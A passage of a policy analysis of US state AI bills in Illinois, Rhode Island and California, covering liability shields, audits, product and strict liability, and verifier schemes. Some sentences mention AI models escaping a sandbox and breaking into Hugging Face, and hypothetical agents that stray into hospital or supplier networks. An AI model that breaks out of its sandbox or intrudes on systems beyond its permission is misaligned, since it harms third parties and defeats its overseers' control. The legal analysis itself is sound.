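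Parents would therefore have had to sue under ordinary tort law, as they can today, perhaps citing a violation as evidence of negligence. The two bills still differed greatly on liability, but only because SB 3444 would have taken away existing claims. Neither bill created new claims for victims, unlike some product liability bills that senators heard the same day.

### OpenAI changes its position

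In mid-May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to a report by the publication Transformer that Miller quoted. Niedermeyer wrote that OpenAI had supported the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the liability provision for an endorsement.

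This explanation is only partly convincing. The interest in common standards was real, as the 2025 letter to Newsom shows, but the shield was central to SB 3444. The bill did not require developers to publish a protocol or penalize them for failing to publish one. Publication was only a condition for immunity, so almost nothing would have remained without the shield. Cutinello also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", which suggests that the company had more than a passing interest in it.

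Public criticism probably contributed to the change. Transformer reported that OpenAI's support for the bill had caused outrage, and quoted Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who called it a contender for the "worst state AI bill of all time." By May, OpenAI also had an alternative that offered common standards without the political damage. Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both hired lobbyists in Springfield and joined negotiations over a package of AI bills.

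The main bill in that package was SB 315. It had sat in the Senate's Assignments Committee since April 2025, and on May 11, 2026, Edly-Allen filed an amendment that turned it into a frontier AI bill. Transformer traced the new text to SB 3261, though its title and state agency match those in another of her February bills, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026).

Cunningham helped present the package (Schweikert, 2026, *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*) and later became a co-sponsor of SB 315. His own bill, SB 3444, missed its deadline. It went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, the day after the Senate passed SB 315, and the legislature's record lists no vote on it (Illinois General Assembly, 2026, *SB3444*). Such a bill can still be revived, as SB 315 was, but by then OpenAI had disowned SB 3444's most important provision.

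### What SB 315 requires

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, closely follows SB 53 and the final RAISE Act. It uses the same thresholds for frontier models and large developers. Its definition of catastrophic risk matches California's, including the narrow clause on cyberattacks, and likewise leaves "cyberattack" undefined.

| Subject | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315, as enacted |
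|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence suits over a catastrophe | Barred if the developer met the conditions | Existing claims kept | Existing claims kept |
| Release that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk | No rule | Prohibited | No rule |
| Yearly independent audit | No | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Child-safety duties | None | Yes | None |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | None | 15 days | 72 hours |
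| Maximum penalty for a large developer | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Moore reported that Edly-Allen attributed the switch from SB 3261 to "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the negotiations, but he did not report who set the red lines. The child-safety rules remained for a time in a House bill by Representative Daniel Didech, which Anthropic also supported, but Didech later sponsored SB 315 in the House.

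The act's registration and whistleblower rules take effect on January 1, 2027, and its safety framework and audit requirements begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The rules on incident reports, false statements and transparency reports have no separate start date, so they also apply from 2027. The delay for frameworks should make little practical difference, because California already requires large developers to publish and follow them.

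A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, and has 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority of an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines match New York's, and the same narrow definition of an incident limits how much early warning they provide.

Only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties, and only against large developers. A company that skipped its audit in 2028 and again in 2029 could owe up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for the second. The rules on registration and fees match New York's.

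SB 315 does not let injured people sue under the act, but it states that its duties do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law. SB 3444 would have limited them. If an autonomous agent injured 100 hospital patients, all of them could still bring negligence claims under SB 315, and a published audit might give them new evidence that the developer had broken its own safety commitments.

### How the audits work

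Each year, a large developer must hire a third party to check whether it has complied with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and public statements. A company that becomes a large developer after 2027 has 90 days before the requirement applies. The auditor must employ or contract people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

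The auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can protect its secrets by making the auditor read material on the developer's premises and by restricting note-taking or copying. Some precautions make sense, because a description of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. But an auditor who cannot take notes will have trouble writing a detailed report.

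The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, explain the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Unlike SB 53, the audit law requires a regular check on companies' promises. The threat of a published audit may matter more than the penalties. A company with $20 billion in revenue can easily afford a $3 million penalty, but it may care a good deal about an auditor's finding that it ignored its own safety rules, especially if plaintiffs can show that finding to a jury.

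SB 315 sets no minimum standard for frameworks, so a company with a vague one could pass its audit every year. The act also doesn't require auditors to identify passages too unclear to check, though SB 3261 would have, and New York's pending S 10373 would.

The state may also see too little of the audit report. The act gives the emergency management agency and the attorney general access to the report "with redactions", so the developer first decides what they can read. A later section exempts unredacted audit reports held by either office from public records requests, which suggests the drafters expected officials to obtain some. SB 3261 was clearer and would have let the attorney general inspect the full report on request.

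It is also uncertain who will conduct the audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to develop the necessary expertise. Illinois will not license the auditors, and each developer chooses and pays its own. The rules on payment and financial interests reduce the risk of a lenient audit, but an auditor that hopes to be rehired the next year still has a reason to go easy on the developer.

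Security firms with experience in model safety could compete for these contracts. But the act does not require an auditor to attack the model or test the company's defenses. It also gives independent researchers no right of access and no safe harbor. Developers may let outsiders evaluate an unreleased model, as in California and New York, but they can also refuse.

### Why both companies and both parties supported it

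OpenAI said it endorsed SB 315 because the bill would help produce a national standard. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, told Moore that the United States should eventually have national rules, but that the laws in California, New York and Illinois were "helping to create a de facto nationwide approach." OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", according to MultiState. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that legislators were also seeking a de facto national standard, at the urging of industry lobbyists.

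This reason is believable because the act suited OpenAI's interests. The company already had to meet most of the same requirements in California and soon would in New York, so the main new burden was the audit, which would not start until 2028. The act also gave private parties no new right to sue. Transformer reported that audits were dropped from the RAISE Act a year earlier because of industry opposition, so OpenAI's support for them in Illinois was still a concession.

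SB 315 also lets a developer comply by following a federal law or guidance document that the state agency has approved for this purpose. The federal rules must require independent audits and incident reporting at least roughly equivalent to Illinois's, and a developer that chooses this route violates the Illinois act if it breaks them. This is a stricter version of the outside recognition that OpenAI had wanted, since under SB 3444 signing a testing agreement could have been enough.

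The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its sponsors included the House speaker, Emanuel "Chris" Welch, and the Republican leaders of both chambers. Didech argued in the House that the bill provided "critical protections against the most catastrophic risks", according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

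The House vote was probably unanimous in large part because of what the bill left out. The bill applied to a handful of wealthy companies, two of which had endorsed it, and did not cover smaller businesses that merely use AI. It avoided the most divisive questions about liability because it had no shield, release ban or private right of action. Two large states had already passed similar laws, so members could also discount the warning that Illinois would become an outlier. The Illinois Senate GOP promoted the law in *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), presenting it as a way to hold some of the country's leading AI companies accountable.

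Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6 (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). He said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, because many of them were "captive to special interests" (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). His explanation leaves out the lobbying in Springfield, where two of the largest AI companies had helped negotiate the bill and then asked legislators to pass it.

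## Bills that would let injured people sue developers

Illinois's SB 315 left injured people with the claims they already had, but other state bills would make it easier for them to sue. Illinois's SB 3502 and SB 3590 would treat AI systems as products, and Rhode Island's S 358 would have made frontier developers strictly liable for certain accidents. California's AB 316, which became law in October 2025, removes only one possible defense.

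### The economic case for liability

A company has too little reason to prevent harm if others suffer the consequences. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) considers this the core policy problem of frontier AI and argues that liability addresses it directly by making developers bear the risks they create.

Weil wants developers' liability to be strict. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, to which courts already apply strict liability. Such a rule would give developers a reason to look for safeguards that no court would have thought to require.

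This incentive disappears once the harm exceeds what the company can pay. In Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company would have no financial reason to avoid doing even more harm. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate, which makes this problem central to his theory.

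Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a model that has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The model also has a 1-in-20 chance each year of causing $10 million in damage through a smaller accident of the same kind, such as shutting down one hospital's network. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year would halve both risks. It would prevent about $50 million in harm a year on average, so it is well worth buying. But the developer compares the price only with the money it expects to save for itself.

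| Rule | Average yearly cost to the developer | With the safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | $1.5 million | $0.75 million | $0.75 million |
| Ordinary damages and $40 billion of compulsory insurance | $5.5 million | $2.75 million | $2.75 million |
| Ordinary damages, plus $1.98 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident | $100.5 million | $50.25 million | $50.25 million |

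The developer would not buy the safeguard if it faced only ordinary damages. Insurance helps because it makes more money available to victims and because the premium falls when the developer becomes safer, if the insurer can measure the risk. In this example, insurance still doesn't help enough, since even $50 billion is only 5 percent of the possible loss.

Weil's solution is the punitive damages in the last row. The catastrophe costs society an average of $100 million a year, of which the developer would pay only $1 million. Dividing the remaining $99 million by the 1-in-20 chance of the smaller accident gives $1.98 billion in punitive damages, which the developer can afford. The example simplifies the method in Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, which aims to make developers' expected payments roughly equal to the harm they expect to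 cause.

Others would rely more on insurance. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes copying the rules for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, nobody else could be sued over them, and the law would cap damages and require insurance. The cap and the ban on other suits would limit insurers' losses, so they would offer affordable coverage. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI losses seen so far, but those losses are tiny compared with $1 trillion. According to Harvard College's announcement of a talk (2026), by February 2026 Weil was proposing to combine strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

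Near-miss damages have serious problems of their own. A court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The award in the example is also 198 times the actual damage, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above nine times the actual damage would be constitutional. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that current law greatly limits punitive damages. It proposes expanding them, but a state legislature might not be able to do that alone.

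The developer might also find a cheap way to prevent the smaller accident without making the catastrophe any less likely. In the example, a $5 million filter that did this would save the developer almost $100 million a year and leave the public in nearly the same danger. Weil conceded the point in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and replied that the size of the award should depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. This correction is right in principle, but it requires the court to make yet another estimate.

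The bills in Illinois, Rhode Island and California deal with cases in which a victim cannot prove her claim against a company that could afford to pay. None of them includes near-miss damages or compulsory insurance, which address a harder problem.

### Product liability in Illinois

State Senator Rachel Ventura filed SB 3502, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in February 2026. Edly-Allen filed SB 3590, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), the same day. The two bills appear to be identical apart from their titles.

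Both bills would define every generative AI system as a product, with no threshold for computing power, so the hospital patient would not have to prove that the system is a product rather than a service. They would also define harm to include financial, reputational and emotional injury. She would therefore have a claim even if the attacker had only published her medical file, which negligence law usually does not allow.

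Although these are product liability bills, they are not strict. A developer would be liable only if it failed to use reasonable care in one or more of three areas:

- the design of the product;
- the instructions or warnings that came with it;
- an express warranty, meaning a factual promise about its safety that proved untrue.

A warning would not have stopped the attacker, and the patient never relied on a promise from the developer, so she would have to argue defective design. She would have to prove that the developer knew or should have known of the danger and that a practical alternative would have reduced it. The alternative could be a different way of training, testing or releasing the model, but it must not significantly impair the product's usefulness to its "intended and legitimate users". If those users include penetration testers, she could not simply argue that the model should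 have refused all hacking requests. She might succeed by showing that the developer could have verified users' identities.

The bills' wording could still defeat her claim. They join the three grounds with "and", so a literal reading would require her to prove all of them, including the warranty she never saw. Later subsections treat each ground as a separate kind of lawsuit, which suggests that the drafters meant "or". In a design case, she would also have to prove that the developer *accounted for* foreseeable unintended uses, which is presumably the reverse of what the drafters intended. She would still have her ordinary negligence claim, because the bills supplement existing tort law.

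Courts would presume that a product was not defective if the company had tested it according to industry practice, disclosed the risks and kept records of its red-teaming. Victims could rebut this presumption, so it would protect the company much less than the shield in SB 3444 would have.

The bills would also cover deployers, the businesses that operate an AI system for others to use, unless they have fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users. A deployer would become liable as a developer if it made a material and substantial change to the product, or if it caused the harm by intentionally misusing the product contrary to the express warranty. A hospital that uses a chatbot as its developer intended would do neither. A security company that retrained the chatbot to stop refusing requests for attack code might well have made a substantial change.

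The bills set no minimum size for a developer, and they include anyone who substantially modifies a system for others to use. An independent researcher who fine-tuned an open-weight model to find software flaws and shared the result could therefore count as a developer. The bills exempt products used "strictly for peer-reviewed scientific research", but this exemption would not cover most commercial testing.

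Cutinello reported that Ventura presented her bill at the April 9 hearing and said that without rules companies were "beta testing powerful systems on the entire public". PolicyRisk's *Illinois SB3502* (2026) lists new co-sponsors as late as April 14 and a committee deadline of April 24. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that both Senate bills were still active at a later deadline for third reading, after a House bill that would have let victims recover their legal fees had stalled. However, the frontier AI bill that the legislature passed in May was SB 315.

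### Strict liability in Rhode Island

State Senator Victoria Gu sponsored S 358 in 2025, and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored its House companion, H 5224. The text of H 5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), uses the same thresholds as California's SB 1047. A developer whose model exceeded them would have had to pay for an injury, no matter how careful it had been, if three conditions were met:

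- the injured person was not using the model;
- the model caused the injury by doing something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult of sound mind did it;
- neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended this conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

H 5224 would have treated a developer much like an employer whose employee carelessly injures someone at work. The employer pays even if it hired and supervised the employee well, but only if the employee did something wrong. Because a court cannot easily establish what an AI system intended, the bill would have let a jury presume the intention that a person acting the same way would have had.

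The developer could avoid strict liability by proving that the model met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. If an AI tool checked the hospital's network and missed a flaw that a competent professional would also have missed, the developer would owe nothing under the bill.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) quotes Gu as saying that the bill "narrowly focuses on accidental harms from AI". The bill would not have helped the hospital patient, because the attack was deliberate. It could have helped her if an office worker had asked an agent to find a lost file and the agent had unexpectedly broken into the hospital's network.

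Oddly, the third condition in the Rhode Island text would have spared a developer strict liability for harm from its own tests if it could reasonably have anticipated that harm. OpenAI was itself the user when its models broke into Hugging Face, so if it could reasonably have anticipated the intrusion, Hugging Face would have had to sue for negligence. That claim would have been easier than most, since proof that OpenAI could have anticipated the intrusion is also evidence of carelessness.

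A committee held S 358 for further study on March 18, 2025, according to BillTrack50 (2025). In February 2026 Carson introduced a successor, H 8052, which was broader but in one respect more favorable to developers (Rhode Island General Assembly, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, 2026).

| Subject | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Frontier models and copies | AI systems of any size |
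| Who counts as a developer | Whoever trains a frontier model, or fine-tunes one at great expense | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model |
| Who can sue | People who were not using the model | Anyone injured |
| When the user's conduct prevents the claim | The user intended the harmful conduct or could have anticipated it | The user intended the harmful conduct or caused it through negligence |
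| Effect of proving that the model met a human standard of care | No strict liability | No liability at all |

The last change could have left some victims worse off than if there were no statute. Suppose a developer skipped its safety tests, and its model then injured someone while performing as well as a competent human would have. Under ordinary law, the victim could at least try to sue over the missing tests. H 8052 would have given the developer an "absolute defense", even to claims under existing law.

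A Rhode Island committee held H 8052 for further study on March 26 (BillTrack50, 2026). *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) lists a House bill for people injured by AI among the session's failed bills. The state instead enacted rules on companion chatbots, AI in mental health treatment, and AI tools that document medical visits.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

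AB 316, written by Assemblymember Maggy Krell, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Baker Botts. If a plaintiff alleges that AI harmed her, a defendant who developed, modified or used it may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule applies to AI systems of any size. But the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

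When legislators considered the bill, no defendant was known to have used this defense successfully, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The committee cited a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about $812.

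The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) illustrates the new rule with a navigation system for self-driving cars whose maker skips tests on road closures. A car using the system accelerates into a pedestrian. Under AB 316, the maker could not escape liability by arguing that the software made the decision, but the pedestrian would still have to prove that the maker was careless. According to the analysis, the bill would also prevent defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, but the final text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability.

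AB 316 does little for the hospital patient because the developer would blame the attacker, which the act permits. If an agent had chosen the hospital by itself, the developer could not blame the agent's autonomy, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the choice. Courts may have trouble separating these two arguments because they are so similar. The act also applies to anyone who used the AI, including a penetration tester whose agent strays into the wrong network.

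### The objections

The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) opposed H 5224 in a letter that TechNet also signed. Like SB 1047's critics, it argued that developers have little control over how others use their models. It also argued that whoever controls a stage of an AI system's development should be responsible for that stage. This is a good objection to making developers pay for all misuse, but H 5224 excluded conduct that users or modifiers intended or could have anticipated, which left mostly unexpected behavior by the model itself. The developer may not have foreseen that behavior either, but it chose to release a model it did not fully understand, and without developer liability the injured bystander would bear the cost.

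At the Illinois hearing, Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association said that holding developers liable for the ideas AI produces "would undoubtedly violate the First Amendment" by restricting the public's right to receive information, according to Cutinello. Defendants in existing AI lawsuits have also raised the First Amendment. The objection has some force against SB 3368, another Illinois bill, which would make companies liable for chatbots that give incorrect or dangerous information. It is weaker when an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, because the agent's actions cause the injury. "Undoubtedly" is too strong for SB 3502, which would base liability on whether a developer used reasonable care in designing its product, although a court might see a free-speech problem if the alleged defect was only that a model had explained something. Both Rhode Island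 bills excluded defamation, the tort that most directly concerns speech.

Strict liability could also discourage developers from publishing model weights. H 5224 covered copies that other people had spent up to $1 million fine-tuning. If a copy unexpectedly injured someone, the developer would pay unless the person who modified it should have anticipated the problem. Supporters of liability can answer that somebody has to bear the cost of the injury, but open models also benefit people who never pay the developer. A company that bears all the costs and receives only part of the benefits may withhold a model that would have done more good than harm. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* gives a similar reason for keeping developers' insurance premiums affordable.

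Critics of this approach point out that courts act only after somebody is hurt. Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil disagrees, and he is right that the prospect of a lawsuit can change a company's behavior before anyone is hurt. But the prospect works better if the company knows roughly what a court will decide. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a sponsor of AB 316, told legislators that courts took 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability rules as a corner store. That delay is a good argument for passing a clear statute and a reason not to rely on lawsuits alone.

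In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil also accepts that liability works poorly for uninsurable disasters that are unlikely to come with a warning, and that it cannot properly hold one company responsible for starting a race that makes its rivals less careful. Both limits are good reasons to combine liability with rules that apply before release.

### Security requests under strict liability

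Strict liability would make developers refuse more security work mainly if it covered deliberate misuse. Suppose a developer checks security testers' identities and sells them accounts for $200 a year, but one in 10,000 is a criminal who uses the model to do $5 million in damage. The damage averages $500 per account, so a developer strictly liable for misuse would lose an average of $300 on each one. It could refuse these customers or raise the price above $500, which a hospital's consultant might pay but a volunteer probably would not.

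Under a negligence rule, the developer would owe nothing if a court accepted the identity check as reasonable care. The testers' work might prevent far more than $500 in damage per account, but most of that benefit goes to their clients. A developer strictly liable for misuse would therefore refuse dual-use requests more often than is good for society.

The Rhode Island bills would have largely avoided this result because they excluded intended misuse. They would have given developers little new reason to refuse requests for attack code, but a good reason to restrict agents that work unsupervised. For example, a tester might have permission to attack one hospital, but her agent might also break into a supplier's network. Under H 5224, the developer would have been strictly liable to the supplier if the tester could not reasonably have anticipated the break-in. Under H 8052, the developer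 could have been liable even if the tester knew there was some risk, as long as she had taken reasonable care.

The Illinois bills would probably burden security work less, since they require only reasonable care and protect a product's usefulness to legitimate users. These predictions are based on the bills' texts, and developers might respond differently.

### Why AB 316 passed

AB 316 passed the Assembly 78 to 0 and the Senate 38 to 0 in September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). It most likely drew no opposing votes because it changed so little. It removed a defense that no defendant was known to have used successfully and created no new claim. One supporter, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, said the bill would not make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their cases.

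Opponents found it hard to defend what the bill prohibited. TechNet warned that AB 316 would create strict liability, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability. By June, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce were jointly saying they understood the bill's purpose and feared only that courts would exclude relevant evidence about AI systems.

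The Senate's September 2 amendments addressed this concern by expressly protecting such evidence. The Children's Advocacy Institute (2025) told Governor Newsom that the amendments had removed the opposition. That is plausible, though the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) still listed both groups as opponents that day.

The Illinois and Rhode Island bills allowed no such easy compromise, because their purpose was to let more injured people win their lawsuits. The Illinois bills and H 8052 also covered businesses of almost any size, so many more companies had reason to object. But breadth doesn't fully explain why the bills stalled, since the 2025 Rhode Island bill covered only frontier models and still did not get out of committee. The Business Coalition had warned that Rhode Island might lose access to the most advanced models, a more worrying threat for a small state than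 for California.

Weil wrote that most objections to his proposals came from people who doubted the catastrophic risk or the proposals' political chances, rather than from people who accepted the risk but thought liability was the wrong response. The opposition in Rhode Island and Illinois doesn't quite fit that description, because businesses there objected to paying for other people's use of AI and to treating AI as a product. Illinois senators who wanted to act on AI could also support SB 315, which did not create a new kind of private lawsuit against companies.

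## California's SB 813 and outside verification of AI developers

State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally would have given AI developers a defense against lawsuits over injuries caused by a model if a state-approved private organization had certified that model. The version Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, does not include this defense. It creates a voluntary system for recognizing expert verifiers, and a companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors.

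### How certification would have worked

The March 2025 version called the verifiers "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a scheme with four steps:

1. A private organization applied to the attorney general with a plan. The plan had to explain how it would audit developers, address risks such as cyberattacks, and decide when an updated model needed a new certificate.
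2. The attorney general assessed the applicant's staff, plan and independence from the AI industry. If the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", the attorney general designated the organization as a verifier for three years.
3. The verifier certified that a developer had taken "heightened care" and followed best practices. It withdrew the certificate if the model stopped meeting its requirements.
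4. If someone sued over an injury, the defendant could defeat the claim by proving that the model held a certificate at the time.

The attorney general could not modify a verifier's plan but could revoke the verifier's designation for reasons such as systematically ignoring the plan or certifying a model that caused significant harm. The scheme resembled the one Ball proposed in 2025.

### What protection each version offered

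The original defense applied to claims for personal injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct. It was an affirmative defense, but a developer only had to prove that its model had a certificate, so it protected developers almost as well as a liability shield.

If the model in the hospital example had been certified under SB 813, the patient would have lost her negligence claim against the developer, even if the developer had recklessly ignored warnings about the attacker's account. Illinois's SB 3444 would have let her sue, because its shield covered only much larger disasters and excluded reckless conduct. But SB 813 did require an outside organization to approve the model.

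The committee thought the defense would also protect businesses that used a certified model. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems with a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from either the company or the developer.

McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had used due care. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyzed this version in May. A plaintiff could have overcome the presumption with evidence of carelessness, which a negligence claim requires anyway, so the presumption would mainly have helped developers facing weak cases. Unlike the original defense, it would not have blocked strict liability claims, which do not depend on whether the developer used care.

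Successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that later versions dropped the presumption too.

| Version | Effect of certification or an audit in a lawsuit | Claims affected |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defense, for businesses using the model as well as developers | Personal injury and property damage, except intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption that the developer used due care | Personal injury and property damage |
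| January 2026 | No special protection | None |
| Signed in September 2026 | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case | Any claim that AI caused harm |

### What the signed law allows

SB 813 no longer includes any protection from lawsuits. The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) provides only that an audit performed under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer could tell the jury about its audit, and the patient could argue that the audit missed the problem or that the developer ignored its findings.

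The Government Operations Agency, which oversees the system, has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", the act's new name for verifiers. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing them, taking into account problems such as conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity. The act sets no deadline for designating the first verifier.

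A verifier may assess a model's risks and charge the developer a market rate. It cannot demand access to a model or block a model's release, and developers do not have to hire one. After its first year, a verifier must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on any changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence.

The clause on lawsuits is unclear about which standards count. It originally referred to standards "published" under the act, but amendments on August 24 changed "published" to "identified" and removed the state's duty to write AI safety standards. The Business Software Alliance objected in *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) that nobody would know who identifies a standard or how. The objection is sound, because the act requires the agency to identify existing standards only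 when it writes the criteria for verifiers. Some of those standards may concern how auditors should behave rather than how safe a model should be.

The trade group also feared that companies would feel compelled to buy audits in case somebody sued them. It wanted the act to state that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence, but the legislature did not add this. The act may add only modest pressure, since courts could already consider whether a company had followed industry practice.

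### The auditor registry in AB 1405

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law. Newsom signed it the same day as SB 813, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the signed text. The Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of these auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering, though the act sets no penalty for unregistered auditors.

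The audit report must describe any shortcomings and possible remedies, whether the company followed its own safety rules, and what the auditor could not examine. The auditor gives the report to the company and does not have to publish it, but must keep it and the supporting documents for at least ten years. If the hospital patient sued the developer, she could ask the court to order disclosure of the report and those documents.

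The agency may investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry, and refer violations to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the rules by following their own professional standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. An earlier version of the registry would have cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the agency's estimate in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

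Neither the registry nor SB 53 requires audits, so a frontier developer in California can comply with all three laws without hiring an auditor.

### The case for expert verifiers

The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes McNerney as arguing that independent experts could write standards and "nimbly adapt to evolving technology". Academics who supported the bill similarly argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to anticipate its future capabilities.

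This argument is a good one for technical tests. Within weeks of OpenAI's models escaping their sandbox in July 2026, a verifier could have required stronger isolation for hacking tests. The legislature would have had to pass a bill, and a court to wait for a lawsuit. Verifiers could also employ specialists whom a state agency might struggle to hire.

But expertise does not settle how much risk the public should accept. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute objected that the original bill left this decision to private organizations with too little direction from legislators. A June 2026 version proposed a seven-member commission to write standards for AI. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the state could write them for every use of AI, arguing that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years.

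The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, which praised the commission because it could update standards that would become obsolete if written into statute. The August amendments removed the commission, so the signed law lacks that advantage. Verifiers can still update their own methods quickly, but developers don't have to meet the verifiers' standards.

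### Lenient verifiers and lost claims

The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that verifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. If one verifier required three months of attack testing and another required two weeks, both certificates would have given the developer the same defense under the bill's March 2025 version, so the developer would have had good reason to choose the easier one. A certified developer would also have had less reason to look for new dangers.

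The attorney general's power to revoke a designation was meant to prevent this, since a verifier that approved a dangerous model could have lost its whole business. But the attorney general had no clear way to monitor verifiers between their annual reports. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, estimated that only a handful of organizations were qualified, and counted itself among them. With so few alternatives, the attorney general might have hesitated to remove one.

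Victims would have borne the losses from a bad certificate. The coalition gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. If the drone's AI system had a certificate, the developer would have had a complete defense, even if the attorney general had already begun removing the verifier. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that no special defense was necessary, since a developer could already show a court that it had followed good outside standards, and the court could disregard poor ones.

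The signed laws include several safeguards against lenient verifiers. Under SB 813, a verifier's payment cannot depend on its findings, and the agency must consider whether the verifier is free from the developer's control. An August draft also ruled out "financial" dependence on the developer, but the final text omits that word. A verifier could therefore earn most of its income from one developer if it convinced the agency that the money did not affect its judgment.

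AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own work and from seeking a job with a client during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from working for the client for 12 months afterward. Under the signed law, auditors can start negotiating for a job the day after their work on the audit ends, so they may still be reluctant to offend the client.

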